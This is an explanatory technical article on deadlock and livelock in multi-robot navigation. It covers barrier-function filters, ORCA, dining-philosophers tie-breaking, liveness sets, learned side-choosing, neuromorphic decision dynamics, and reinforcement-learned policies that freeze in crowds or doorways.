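- **Three robots** have two kinds of deadlock. Either all three touch one another in a triangle, or they form a chain in which the middle robot touches the other two.
- **With more robots**, the number of possible contact patterns grows very fast. Grover and colleagues count 4 patterns for three robots and 18 for four. Rings and open chains alone give at least ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! patterns for N robots, which is nearly two million for ten.

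The two-robot result suggests that head-on deadlock should be rare in practice, and the example supports this. If one robot stands a centimetre off the line, its desired velocity has a small component that slides it around the other, and the offset doubles about every third of a second. The pair rotates a quarter turn in under three seconds and is soon free. When Grover and colleagues tried the experiment with small wheeled Khepera robots, sensor noise made perfect alignment so hard that they had to start the two robots in a simulated deadlock. However, three robots did deadlock in the laboratory, and someone had to intervene.

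### Rotating out of a deadlock

Since the filter itself leads the robots into deadlock, Grover and colleagues switch it off to get them out. Their algorithm has three phases.

1. The robots run the filter as usual. When their speeds fall below a small threshold while they are still away from their goals, the algorithm declares a deadlock.
2. The robots rotate around their common centre, which stays fixed, and keep exactly the minimum separation until they have changed places.
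3. Each robot drives straight to its goal with its original controller. The goals now lie on opposite sides, so the distance between the robots never shrinks.

They prove that two robots following these phases stay safe, do not fall back into deadlock and reach their goals. They call the extension to three robots trivial, but the algorithm handles only three robots deadlocked in a triangle, because that was the only pattern they saw in simulations and experiments. It does not cover three robots in a chain, or four or more robots.

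The rotation also needs room. If the robots in the head-on example are 1 metre wide, they cover a circle 2 metres across as they turn. In a narrower corridor, the second phase would push them into the walls, which the proof does not include.

### How often robots deadlock

Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, measured how often robots get stuck. They simulated five disc-shaped robots in a round enclosure, with the robots covering about a sixth of the floor, and tested five policies on the same 100 random sets of starting points and destinations. They judged every run still unfinished after 100 seconds to be permanently stuck.

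| Policy | Stuck runs out of 100 | Stuck runs with a wider margin | Average time of finished runs, no added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer that knows every robot's desired command | 0 | 0 | 13.0 s |
| Each robot takes full responsibility for avoiding the others | 3 | 11 | 17.4 s |
| Each robot takes half the responsibility | 4 | 5 | 17.3 s |
| Each robot plans for everyone, without knowing their desired commands (CCS2) | 4 | 5 | 14.6 s |
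| As CCS2, but each robot corrects its plan by watching what the others do (PCCA) | 0 | 0 | 12.8 s |

The third policy splits responsibility in the same way as the filter above. A 4% deadlock rate is high for robots that start at random, given that two-robot deadlocks have probability zero. But with five robots and a wall, a robot that begins to slide around one neighbour can run into another.

Jankovic and Santillo widened the margins because robots had collided under full responsibility. Under that policy, each robot checked only its own acceleration, so two robots could both calculate that it was safe to speed up. In the worst case, their centres came within 3.6 units of each other, when touching distance was 4. Widening each policy's margin to cover its own worst violation stopped the collisions under full responsibility but raised the number of stuck runs from 3 to 11. The other increases,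 from 4 to 5, are too small to mean much.

PCCA matched the central computer without messages between robots, although each robot had to measure or estimate the others' accelerations. *Multi-agent systems with CBF-based controllers*, a later study by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang, explains the difference by analysing two agents deciding which crosses an intersection first. Each policy has resting states in which neither goes. A policy avoids deadlock when these states are unstable, because the slightest disturbance then grows until one agent leads. If the states are stable, the agents return to waiting after a disturbance.

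### The same failure in ORCA

In velocity-obstacle methods, a robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time and avoids them. In the original method, each robot chose its velocity as if the others would hold their course. Two approaching robots could therefore both swerve, find the way ahead clear, swerve back and find it blocked again, which is a livelock. Reciprocal versions stopped this oscillation by having each robot make half of the correction.

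The best-known of these is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. For each neighbour, it draws a line through the space of possible velocities and permits only those in the half-plane on one side. It then uses a fast calculation called a linear program to find the permitted velocity closest to the desired one. The barrier filter uses the same rule, and the result is the same for the two robots standing head-on. They are already at the minimum separation, so the line for the left robot permits only x-velocities of zero or less, and the closest permitted velocity to its desired +1.1 is zero. ORCA looks further ahead than the barrier filter, so robots in open space may begin to turn before they meet, but it has no way to get them moving again once they have stopped. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues,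 2023) reports that the arrangement of these half-planes often causes deadlock.

Recent comparisons seldom count those deadlocks separately. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) tested ORCA and two barrier-function controllers on 250 simulated scenarios with 4 to 32 car-like robots. All three got fewer robots safely to their goals than the researchers' own method, which models the choice to go or yield as a changing opinion and succeeded every time. The comparison reports successes and separations, so it does not show how many failures were standstills and how many were collisions.

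### Why doorways, corridors and crossings are worse

Chandra and colleagues use the term "social mini-games" for doorways, hallways and corridor intersections, where robots must settle who goes first. People manage this easily. When two people reach a door together, one slows just enough to let the other through.

The balance of forces explains why robots have much more trouble at a doorway than on open floor. Suppose two robots, each 0.6 metres wide, arrive side by side at a door 0.9 metres wide, both heading straight through. Each touches the other robot on one side and a doorpost on the other. From the centre of the right-hand robot, the doorpost is 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead and the other robot is 90 degrees to the left. The robot's desired direction lies between them, so the pushes from the two contacts can together cancel the pull of the goal.

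In open space that balance needed perfect alignment, but at the door the two contacts block a whole range of directions, so the robots can deadlock without it. The right-hand robot would still be stuck if its goal were 20 degrees further to the right, or if both robots shifted by a centimetre.

Two robots that block each other in open space can get free by drifting sideways. If they meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, one has to back up. Robots that keep to their lanes at a crossing can't drift sideways either, so they can only speed up or slow down.

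### Random nudges

The usual first remedy is to add a small random movement when a robot stalls. Any robot can do this without communicating, and it works for groups of any size, although Chandra and colleagues note that it makes paths longer than necessary.

In the head-on example, suppose each robot steps 1 centimetre to one side or the other at random. Half the time they step to opposite sides of the line, and the offset grows until they pass. Otherwise they step to the same side, still face each other head-on, drift back to the original line and stop. Each attempt halves the chance that they are still stuck, so they escape eventually with probability 1, but not within any guaranteed time. At the doorway, a small nudge leaves the robots wedged, and they can go on nudging and stopping indefinitely.

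Grover and colleagues object more generally that a nudge may not prevent another deadlock, because the filter that caused the first one takes over again afterward. A nudge can also break the safety guarantee if it bypasses the filter. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) proposes a more purposeful correction that adjusts the command to move the robot out of its stuck state. The new command may cause a collision, so when a short forecast predicts one, the method switches to a slower planner that looks several steps ahead.

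### Keeping right

A shared rule such as "keep right" removes chance. If two robots face each other and each moves to its own right, they go to opposite sides of the line between them and pass at the first attempt. Grover and colleagues' rotation relies on the same idea. Chandra and colleagues report that such rules perform better than random nudges but that many do not extend to more than three robots.

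A rule about which side to pass on doesn't determine which robot goes first in a narrow place. Suppose two robots meet face to face in a doorway that fits only one. Both back out a little and move to their right, which leaves each beside the door on its own side of the wall. With the doorway clear, both head for it again and meet in the same place. If they are identical and start together, this can repeat forever.

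### Timeouts and backing up

Under a timeout rule, a robot counts as deadlocked when it has made too little progress for too long. In *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022), each robot adds up the distance it has covered over a set number of time steps. If the total is too small and the robot has not reached its goal, it temporarily rotates the goal to a different direction, then restores the original goal once it is moving again. According to the paper, robots may still repeat a cycle of behaviours that takes them from one deadlock to another.

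*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlock with every barrier-function method it tested in a long multi-vehicle experiment. Its detector is triggered when two vehicles keep similar headings for one second, and it then makes both turn for another second. Vehicles that keep driving side by side would also trigger it, though their behaviour is closer to livelock. The researchers chose one second by trial because it detected deadlock reliably and interfered little with normal driving. A shorter limit would trigger the manoeuvre in vehicles that were only waiting their turn.

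Backing up is the only one of these manoeuvres that can clear a narrow corridor, but two identical robots that time out together will reverse and return at the same time, like the four cars in the ring. Random waiting times make repeated conflicts less likely. Suppose each robot backs away from the doorway, waits a random time between 0 and 9 seconds, and needs 3 seconds to get through. Their attempts overlap with probability 1 − (6/9)², or 56%, and after five rounds about 5% of pairs are still stuck. Waits of up to 30 seconds cut the probability of overlap to 19% per round but raise the average wait from 4.5 seconds to 15.

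Livelock is also harder to detect than deadlock, because the robots keep moving. A detector that measures distance travelled will miss two robots that repeatedly retreat and return. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a search-based route planner, instead detects robots whose estimated distance to the goal alternately rises and falls, and gives them a wider choice of movements.

### Building a preference into the controller

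Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, try to prevent the tie instead of repairing it. Their robots travel along straight corridors that cross at one point, and a central computer chooses all their accelerations in a single optimisation. As well as penalising departures from the desired commands, it penalises certain combinations of accelerations. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the penalty includes the term

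```
u_m (q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)
```

where u_m is the hardest possible braking, a negative number, and q₁₂ and q₂₁ are weights that the designer sets. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the term is lowest when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to yield. This is a preference and not a fixed order, so robot 1 can still go first if it arrives well ahead.

The term changes the robots' commands before they come close enough for the safety condition to act. Giving more weight to one robot's desired command would not do this, because both robots can receive exactly their desired commands until the safety condition acts. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the weights and the desired commands that rule out any state in which all the robots have stopped and none has cleared the crossing. The proof covers any number of identical robots, but it needs the central computer, which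 must know every robot's position and speed.

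## Breaking ties without communication

The controller of Rostomyan and colleagues relies on its designer's choice of who should yield and on a central computer. Robots that meet by chance at a doorway may have neither. If they cannot exchange messages, each must decide whether to go or wait based on what it sees, and their decisions must be compatible.

### Why identical agents cannot avoid deadlock

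Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that, in one version of this problem, no deterministic program can guarantee that any of the dining philosophers ever eats. In this version, the philosophers all run the same program and start in the same state. They also have no supervisor or central memory, so they affect one another only through what neighbours share, such as the fork between them.

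The proof describes an unlucky order of events. Suppose five philosophers start in the same state and act in turn around the table, each taking a single step, such as checking a fork and picking it up if it is free. Because their states are identical, they all take the same step. If that step is to reach for the left fork, each reaches for a different fork, and the forks are either all free or all taken. The philosophers therefore end every round in identical states. None can ever end a round holding two forks, because all five would then hold two, and there are only five forks on the table.

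*On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, by Herescu and Palamidessi, lists four solutions, each of which gives up one of the conditions. Two make the agents or the resources different from one another. A designer can number the forks, or colour the philosophers alternately yellow and blue and have the yellow ones pick up the left fork first and the blue ones the right. The other two, a central monitor and a box holding one ticket fewer than there are philosophers, need something that every philosopher can access.

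### Choosing at random

Lehmann and Rabin kept both conditions and gave up determinism instead.

1. A hungry philosopher chooses left or right at random.
2. The philosopher waits until the fork on that side is free and picks it up.
3. If the other fork is free, the philosopher picks it up too and eats.
4. If it is not, the philosopher puts the first fork down and goes back to step 1.

This works because neighbours sometimes choose away from each other, one going left and the neighbour on the right going right. Neither then reaches first for the fork between them, so it will probably be free when one of them first tries to take it. If five philosophers choose at the same time, the chance that at least one pair of neighbours does this is 30 in 32, because it fails to happen only when all five pick the same side. Lehmann and Rabin prove that a deadlock has probability zero, even if an adversary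 who knows all past choices but no future ones decides who acts next.

The algorithm guarantees that some philosopher eats, but not that every philosopher does. The same adversary can, with probability 1, starve all but one of them. Lehmann and Rabin therefore add a courtesy rule. Each philosopher signals hunger to both neighbours, and each pair of neighbours records which of them ate last. A philosopher who ate more recently than a hungry neighbour may not start with the fork they share. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats, with probability 1.

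Both versions rely on each fork having only two users. Herescu and Palamidessi show that if six philosophers share three forks, an adversary has at least a 1 in 16 chance of preventing anyone from ever eating again, even if every philosopher keeps getting turns. The courteous version also fails in many such layouts. This matters for robots because three or four of them may want the same patch of floor. Herescu and Palamidessi's remedy is to have the philosophers number the forks at random, which creates the kind of order a designer would otherwise impose.

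Agents that must take turns therefore need some difference between them, whether from chance, position, identity or noise. Physical robots nearly always have one, since no two arrive at exactly the same moment. But their controller must also turn a small difference into a clear turn order. In the force-balance account of deadlock, the two robots wedged side by side in a doorway stayed stuck even when they were a centimetre off centre.

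### Forcing unequal speeds at a doorway

Chandra and colleagues break ties by requiring one robot to move much faster than the other. Their correction is "minimally invasive", meaning that the robot keeps its heading and changes its speed as little as possible.

Suppose two robots of length l are both at distance d from a doorway. The leader has to travel d + l to get its whole body past the doorway before the follower has travelled d.

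```
(d + l) / v_leader  ≤  d / v_follower

so   v_leader / v_follower  ≥  1 + l/d
```

The leader needs to be only 1.2 times as fast at five body lengths away, but twice as fast at one body length, which is the ratio Chandra and colleagues use as their standard. At shorter distances a ratio of 2 is too small, so the correction has to come early.

The "liveness set" contains every combination of speeds in which one robot is at least twice as fast as the other. If the current speeds are outside the set, the robots move to the nearest combination inside it. When the faster robot is moving at a and the slower at b, that combination is

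```
leader     2(2a + b) / 5
follower    (2a + b) / 5
```

Two robots both moving at 1 metre per second therefore change to 1.2 and 0.6. Adjusting both speeds gives a total squared change of 0.2² + 0.4², or 0.20, whereas halving only the follower's speed would give 0.25. If the robots are 1 metre long and 1 metre from the door, the leader clears it after 1.67 seconds, just as the follower arrives, so the rule leaves no margin.

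However, the combination of 0.6 and 1.2 is just as near, and the geometry favours neither robot. Chen and Chandra (2025) prove in *LIVEPOINT* that the correction always exists and is unique, but only if the two speeds differ. When the speeds are identical to within numerical precision, Chandra and colleagues switch briefly to a centralised auction, which they say is rarely necessary. Measurement error is a more likely problem, because if each robot calculates that it is the slower one, both slow to 0.6 and the tie remains.

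LIVEPOINT applies the rule to robots that see their surroundings only as a cloud of points from a depth sensor. Before each move, it measures the angle between the line joining the robots and their relative velocity. This angle is close to zero when the robots are heading for a tie, and the speed rule takes effect when it is below 0.3 radians. LIVEPOINT avoids collisions using a control barrier function built from the nearest points.

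Chen and Chandra simulated two flying robots, each 0.2 metres wide, at a doorway 0.3 metres wide and at an intersection.

| Method | Doorway, 50 runs | Intersection, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LIVEPOINT | all succeeded | all succeeded |
| LIVEPOINT without the speed rule | all collided | all collided |
| ORCA | all collided | all collided |
| Look-ahead planner with a barrier function | all collided | all deadlocked |

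Each method gave the same outcome in all 50 runs at a location, so the runs probably differed very little and are weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would be. Removing the speed rule led to collisions rather than standstills, although the barrier function was still active. In this test, the rule mainly made up for a safety filter that did not handle a second moving robot. The simulation also updated the robots one at a time in a fixed order, which gave them a difference that independent robots would not have. Chandra and colleagues tested their original version on small cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot, and report that the robots passed through narrow spaces at the same rate as people.

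The rule becomes harder to satisfy in larger groups. The speeds of every two robots must differ by at least a factor of 2, so among five robots the fastest has to move at least 16 times as fast as the slowest.

### Learning which side to pass on

Two robots that meet head-on in open space can pass each other without deciding who goes first, as long as they choose compatible sides. Identical robots can do this by both keeping right. Lehmann and Rabin's result does not rule this out, because the robots are not competing for something that only one can have.

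A fixed rule about sides is harder to apply when seven robots cross at once. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, trained a neural network to choose the sides. Their method, WNumMPC, describes each choice with a winding number:

```
w  =  (total change in the direction from robot i to robot j) / (one full turn)
```

Anticlockwise changes count as positive. If another robot starts straight ahead, passes on the left and ends up straight behind, the direction to it turns half a circle anticlockwise, so w is +½. If it passes on the right, w is −½. Both robots measure the same value because the direction from j to i is opposite to the direction from i to j. Their chosen sides are therefore compatible when their target values have the same sign.

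An earlier controller, T-MPC, rewarded a large winding number of either sign. Passing on the left and passing on the right scored equally well, so a robot could keep switching between them. In one simulated crossing of seven robots, five wavered in place before getting through, and the last reached its goal after 9.9 time units. WNumMPC took 7.4 time units from the same starting positions.

WNumMPC splits the work in two. For every other robot, the network outputs a target winding number between −1 and 1, and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that encounter matters. A conventional controller then tries out 80 velocities, made up of 5 speeds in 16 directions. It projects each one ten steps ahead, assuming that the other robots hold their course, and adds up

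```
cost  =  distance from the goal  +  closeness to other robots

         +  average over the other robots j of   α_ij (w_ij − target_ij)²
```

where α_ij is the network's weight for robot j. The robot takes the first step of the cheapest option and repeats the calculation. The network revises its targets every five steps, with a random offset for each robot so that they do not all change their plans together. Chance therefore still plays a part.

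Nakao and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. A robot gained 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 1 for a collision and lost a little for coming too close to another robot. All the robots in a group used the same network, but each group size needed its own training. In one example with five robots, a robot's initial plan was to pass one neighbour on the opposite side from the others, but the plan later changed to passing all the robots still in its way on the same side. This resembles a convention that the robots learned in training.

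The researchers then ran the network, without further training, on seven wheeled tabletop robots, each 3 centimetres across. In 200 trials, each robot had to cross to the opposite side of a circle, and in another 200 the destinations were random. In the crossing trials, WNumMPC succeeded significantly more often than both T-MPC (p = 0.02) and the same controller without winding numbers (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷). With random destinations, where ties are less common, the success rates did not differ significantly. This supports the idea that WNumMPC's advantage comes from breaking ties.

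The method has no proof of progress. The trials took place on an open surface, so they do not show how the method would perform in a doorway. Each robot also had access to the current position, velocity and size of every other robot.

### Making indecision unstable

Sinhmar and colleagues turn the stability analysis by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang into a design method. Their controller, neuromorphic decision dynamics, makes mutual waiting unstable whenever a conflict becomes serious.

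Each robot stays on its planned path and changes only its speed. For every neighbour it can see, it extends both current headings to find where they cross, and marks the stretch of each path on which the two could come too close. From the current speeds it estimates when each robot will enter and leave its stretch. If those time intervals overlap, the robots are in conflict. The robot then combines its conflicts into a single number, the evidence h:

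```
h_i  =  sum over neighbours j of   P_ij · W_ij · tanh( k_g (t_j − t_i) )
```

The pressure P_ij, between 0 and 1, rises with the severity of the conflict. The weights W_ij add up to 1 and direct most of the response to the most urgent conflicts. The last factor compares the entry times t_i and t_j. It is positive if robot i would arrive first, negative if second and zero in a tie. Two more quantities convert the evidence into a speed.

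```
decision      τ_z dz_i/dt  =  −ρ_z z_i  +  tanh(u_i h_i)

attention     τ_u du_i/dt  =  −ρ_u u_i  +  u_0  +  κ_u z_i²

speed         v_i  =  normal speed × (1 + κ_V tanh(κ_z z_i))
```

A positive decision z makes the robot speed up and a negative one makes it slow down. The term −ρ_z z pulls the decision back towards zero, so the robot returns to normal speed once the evidence is gone. The attention u multiplies the evidence. It rests at u_0/ρ_u and rises as the decision becomes firmer, which helps the robot stick to its choice. The constants τ_z and τ_u set how quickly z and u change.

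In an exact tie, h is zero for both robots and z = 0 solves the equations, so both carry on at normal speed towards the same spot. If robot 1 speeds up very slightly, it will arrive a little earlier, which strengthens its evidence for going first and robot 2's evidence for yielding. Robot 2 then slows down, which widens the gap further. The gap keeps growing only if this feedback is stronger than the pull back to zero.

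Sinhmar and colleagues calculate a matrix of how strongly each robot's decision affects every robot's evidence. Shared indecision becomes unstable when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ_max, exceeds a threshold λ*.

```
λ*  =  ρ_z ρ_u / u_0

for two tied robots:   λ_max  =  2 k_g t P κ_V κ_z
```

Let t be the time until the robots reach the contested stretch, and suppose ρ_z = ρ_u = 1, u_0 = 1.5, k_g = 1 per second, κ_V κ_z = 0.5 and t = 3 seconds. The threshold is then 0.67 and λ_max is 3P. In a mild conflict with a pressure of 0.05, λ_max is 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the robots ignore the conflict and keep their normal speeds. In a serious conflict with a pressure of 0.86, λ_max is 2.6, which is above the threshold, so the tie breaks. If τ_z is 0.5 seconds and the motors respond at once, a tiny difference between the two decisions in the serious conflict grows a hundredfold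 in about 0.8 seconds.

In a larger group, the growing pattern always makes some robots speed up and others slow down. In each conflict, the robot with the higher ratio of current speed to normal speed goes first. This ratio falls at every step down the order, so, as with numbered forks, the order cannot form a cycle.

The main theorem says that a designer can choose fixed settings and a sensing range so that the robots always keep a safe distance, settle on an order and clear all their conflicts in finite time. The settings do not depend on how many robots there are. The theorem relies on these conditions:

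- Every robot cooperates and runs this controller.
- No two robots meet head-on, and changes of speed alone can resolve every conflict.
- Robots in conflict can see each other early enough, and each senses a limited number of neighbours.
- Tracking errors, delays and stopping distances stay within known limits, and a robot that goes first can keep moving.
- Only finitely many conflicts arise in an episode, meaning an unbroken period with at least one active conflict.
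- Some small asymmetry exists to start the separation.

Lehmann and Rabin's result would lead us to expect the last condition. Two identical robots in an exact tie would stay tied, and a smaller initial difference between them takes longer to grow. In the example, making that difference a thousand times smaller adds 1.2 seconds. If it could be arbitrarily small, no time limit would hold, so the supplementary proof assumes that the disturbance never falls below some minimum. Sinhmar and colleagues argue that noise, unequal motors and unsynchronised updates always provide such a disturbance.

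The condition on sight may be harder to meet indoors. Consider robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second, a stopping distance of 0.5 metres, a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds and a safety distance of 0.7 metres. If their speed controllers take about half a second to respond, the researchers' starting formula gives a sensing range of 5.4 metres for paths that cross at right angles. At a blind corner, the robots would see each other too late. The range rises to 14.2 metres for robots that approach at 170 degrees, nearly head-on, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 180 degrees. The controller therefore leaves head-on meetings to a path planner, which has to find a way around.

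Every robot arrived safely in the 250 simulated scenarios, but the paths crossed at 70 degrees or more, so these scenarios did not test the controller at its hardest angles. Sinhmar and colleagues also compared methods in two crowded scenes with 15 robots each.

| Method | Colliding pairs, robots crossing a circle | Colliding pairs, intersecting streams |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic decision dynamics | 0 | 0 |
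| LIVEPOINT | 6 | 15 |
| ORCA | 9 | 20 |
| Barrier-function filter on each robot | 16 | 41 |

LIVEPOINT was the best of the older methods in the 250 scenarios, but its success rate fell as the groups grew. This is consistent with how tightly its rule constrains the agents' speeds in a large group.

In a hardware experiment, six TurtleBot3 robots drove along fixed straight routes at about 0.2 metres per second without exchanging messages. They crossed a circle in two trials, and each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between them. Robot 2 went first in one trial and last in the other, so no hidden ranking decided the order. An overhead motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, so the experiment did not test whether onboard sensors would be accurate enough.

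### When one robot does not comply

All three methods assume that the other robots follow the same rules, but a robot that has different software or has broken down does not follow them.

With liveness sets, the outcome depends on whether the faster or the slower robot fails to adapt. Suppose one robot always holds 1 metre per second and the other follows the rule. If the second robot starts very slightly slower, it slows to 0.6, then 0.52, and settles at 0.5, so it passes safely behind. If it starts very slightly faster, it has to go first under the rule. It speeds up to 1.2, then 1.36, and must approach 2 metres per second before the ratio is large enough. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 reaches the door with too small a lead, and only its collision avoidance can prevent a crash.

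WNumMPC recalculates its path based on what the other robots are doing, so it would react to one that held its course. But its network was trained only alongside copies of itself, and Nakao and colleagues tested it only in groups where every robot used the same method. A robot that always passes on the other side would break the convention, and no experiment shows how quickly the network would adapt.

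Under the equations of neuromorphic decision dynamics, one responsive robot can still break a tie with one that keeps a constant speed, although more slowly. If robot 2 ignores robot 1, half of the feedback disappears and λ_max falls from 3P to 1.5P in the example, so indecision becomes unstable at a pressure of 0.44 instead of 0.22. The pressure in a serious conflict is still higher than that. However, the theorem no longer applies, and a robot that sped up whenever it was about to lose its place would undo the separation. Sinhmar and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work and say that robots would need to estimate in real time whether others are cooperating.

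### Who is left waiting

Lehmann and Rabin needed an extra rule to guarantee fairness in the scheduling sense as well as progress, and none of the robot methods has an equivalent. Liveness sets give precedence to the robot that is already slightly faster, so a slow delivery cart that keeps meeting faster robots at the same door yields every time. In Chen and Chandra's simulations, the second robot always gave way. In the doorway scenario, it reached its goal after 11.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the first.

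WNumMPC rewards each robot for reaching its own goal quickly, and Nakao and colleagues report the average delay. This average can be low even when one robot waits much longer than the others. In their seven-robot example, one robot stopped for a while in the middle of the group but still reached its goal.

Neuromorphic decision dynamics gives priority to the robot expected to arrive first, which resembles first come, first served. But it estimates arrival time by dividing the remaining distance by the current speed. A robot that has slowed down to yield therefore gets a later estimate, and a newcomer at full speed can move ahead of it in the order. The theorem guarantees that every conflict clears, provided that only finitely many arise in an episode. If traffic on the main path never stops, new conflicts keep arising and the guarantee no longer applies, so a robot waiting to cross could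 starve.

The courteous philosophers avoid this because each pair keeps a record of who ate last. Robots that only watch one another's movements have no such shared record. They would have to recognise each other and remember past encounters, or rely on an outside system that assigns turns, such as the tokens and reservations used for vehicles.

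## What learned policies do when they meet one another

Designers wrote most of the turn-taking rules described so far, although WNumMPC used a trained network to choose which side to pass on. Many robots and simulated cars now learn their whole behaviour through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase that reward. It will learn to stand still if doing so brings more reward than moving, even if no designer told it to.

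### How a reward can teach a robot to wait

In *CoopUQ*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of robots to move among people. Each robot gained 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 15 for hitting another robot, 20 for hitting a person and 0.1 for every time step. It also earned points for getting closer to the goal, but the example below leaves those out.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and ends early if the robot arrives or crashes. A robot that never moves loses 10 points. A robot that sets off at once and arrives with probability s scores about 10s − 15(1 − s) on average, which is better than −10 only if s is above 0.2. Early in training, a robot that crashes in nine out of ten attempts therefore scores higher by staying still. Once it stops moving, it gets no more practice at getting through, so it may never learn that a more skilful attempt would score higher still.

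A fully trained robot can still face this choice at a doorway wide enough for only one robot. Suppose another robot is waiting beside it, and the first robot estimates that the other will enter in the next time step with probability p. If both enter, they crash. If only the other enters, the first robot follows one step later. If neither enters, they face the same choice again.

```
enter now       10(1 − p) − 15p   =   10 − 25p

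keep waiting    10 − 0.1/p        (the other enters after 1/p steps on average)

waiting is better when   25p² > 0.1,   that is, when p > 0.063
```

The robot should therefore wait if it estimates that the other is more than 6.3% likely to enter at each step. In general, the threshold is the square root of c/(G + L), where c is the penalty for waiting one step, G the reward for arriving and L the penalty for a collision. Raising the collision penalty from 15 points to 150 lowers the threshold to 2.5%.

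Now suppose the robot trained among people who entered in 10% of time steps. Waiting is worth 9 points and entering is worth 7.5, so the robot learns to wait. This works in training because somebody else always goes before long. When two copies of the policy meet, each still acts on the estimate of 10%, but the true figure is zero, so both wait forever.

Letting the robots learn from the delay does not necessarily help. Suppose each robot starts by estimating the other's chance of entering as if it had seen one entry in ten steps, and updates the estimate after every step in which the other stays put. After six such steps, both estimates have fallen to 1 in 16, or 6.25%, which is just below the threshold, so both robots enter at the same moment and crash.

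If each robot instead enters at random with a probability of 6.3% per step, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. It then takes about eight steps on average for at least one robot to enter, and in about 3% of meetings both enter at once and crash. Randomness also breaks the tie for Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers, but a philosopher who finds a fork taken only has to try again.

### Crowds denser than those in training

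What a policy learns in training can also be wrong for a denser crowd. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot in a 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 per square metre. They compared their method, PSS-Social, with three other learned policies trained on the same crowds and with two conventional controllers that were given everyone's exact position and velocity. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without touching anyone with each method, over 500 runs per entry.

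| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people (untrained) | 21 people (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| LSTM-RL (learned) | 91% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 44% | 36% | 28% | 12% |
| SARL (learned) | 47% | 34% | 28% | 10% |
| ORCA (conventional) | 95% | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Social force model (conventional) | 43% | 41% | 36% | 29% |

PSS-Social reached its goal in more than 98% of runs at every density, so nearly all of its failures were collisions along the way. It stood still less than 1% of the time, whereas ORCA stood still for more of the time as the crowd grew denser.

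Much of the difference comes from the format of the network's input. It has a fixed number of slots for pedestrians, sorted by distance, but the program fills only the nearest few and puts the same placeholder in the rest, however many people there are. When Zhang and colleagues removed this limit, extra pedestrians filled slots that had held only the placeholder throughout training. The success rate was 95% with 15 people, 25% with 17 (one more than the training maximum) and 2% with 21. A policy can thus fail abruptly just outside its training conditions, even if the task is barely harder.

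The researchers also changed the reward, because large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They added a smaller penalty for coming close to people, so that the robot would learn to keep clear before it hit anyone. Summed over every neighbour, this penalty grows with the crowd and can outweigh the reward for progress, so they reduced it as more people came near. This makes the robot less sensitive to closeness when it is unavoidable. With 21 pedestrians, this version succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 80% both for a penalty that did not shrink and for no closeness penalty. Results for the other two versions varied by about 7 points between random seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

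The test put one learned robot among simulated pedestrians who followed fixed rules, so it does not show how several copies would behave around one another. *CoopUQ* comes closer, with three robots that share what their sensors detect. They trained with 5 to 10 pedestrians and reached their goals in 90% of familiar scenes. With 12 to 15 pedestrians, their success rate fell by 11%, while it fell by 22% for a method in which each robot relied on its own sensors.

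### Handing a stalled group to a planner

Robots that meet in a narrow passage may have to back up or change order, which learned policies often fail to do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, keep the learned policy for normal travel and call on a search-based planner when a group stalls. Each robot follows waypoints along a route from a known map, and any of three signs triggers the planner:

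- The robot and a neighbour have both been slow for some time, and the neighbour is not getting closer to its target.
- The robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
- The robot and a neighbour are each other's most urgent collision risk, and they are about to meet or pass very close.

The program then lays a small grid over the area and includes only the robots near the stall. An algorithm called Push and Rotate treats them like the pieces of a sliding-tile puzzle, moving them through empty cells until each can reach its next waypoint. The program turns the solution into a list of closely spaced points for each robot. The same learned policy steers each robot along its points and then back to its original route.

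Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation at a doorway 1.5 metres wide and in a corridor of the same width, 5 metres long. Robots started on both sides and had to swap places. A run succeeded only if every robot arrived without a collision.

| Setting | Learned policy alone | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway, 4 robots | 16% | 100% |
| Doorway, 6 robots | 48% | 98% |
| Doorway, 8 robots | 39% | 95% |
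| Corridor, 4 robots | 9% | 100% |
| Corridor, 6 robots | 0% | 100% |
| Corridor, 8 robots | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 runs per setting, but some of its percentages, such as 15.63%, cannot come from 100 runs, so some settings probably had fewer. The differences are large enough that this hardly matters.

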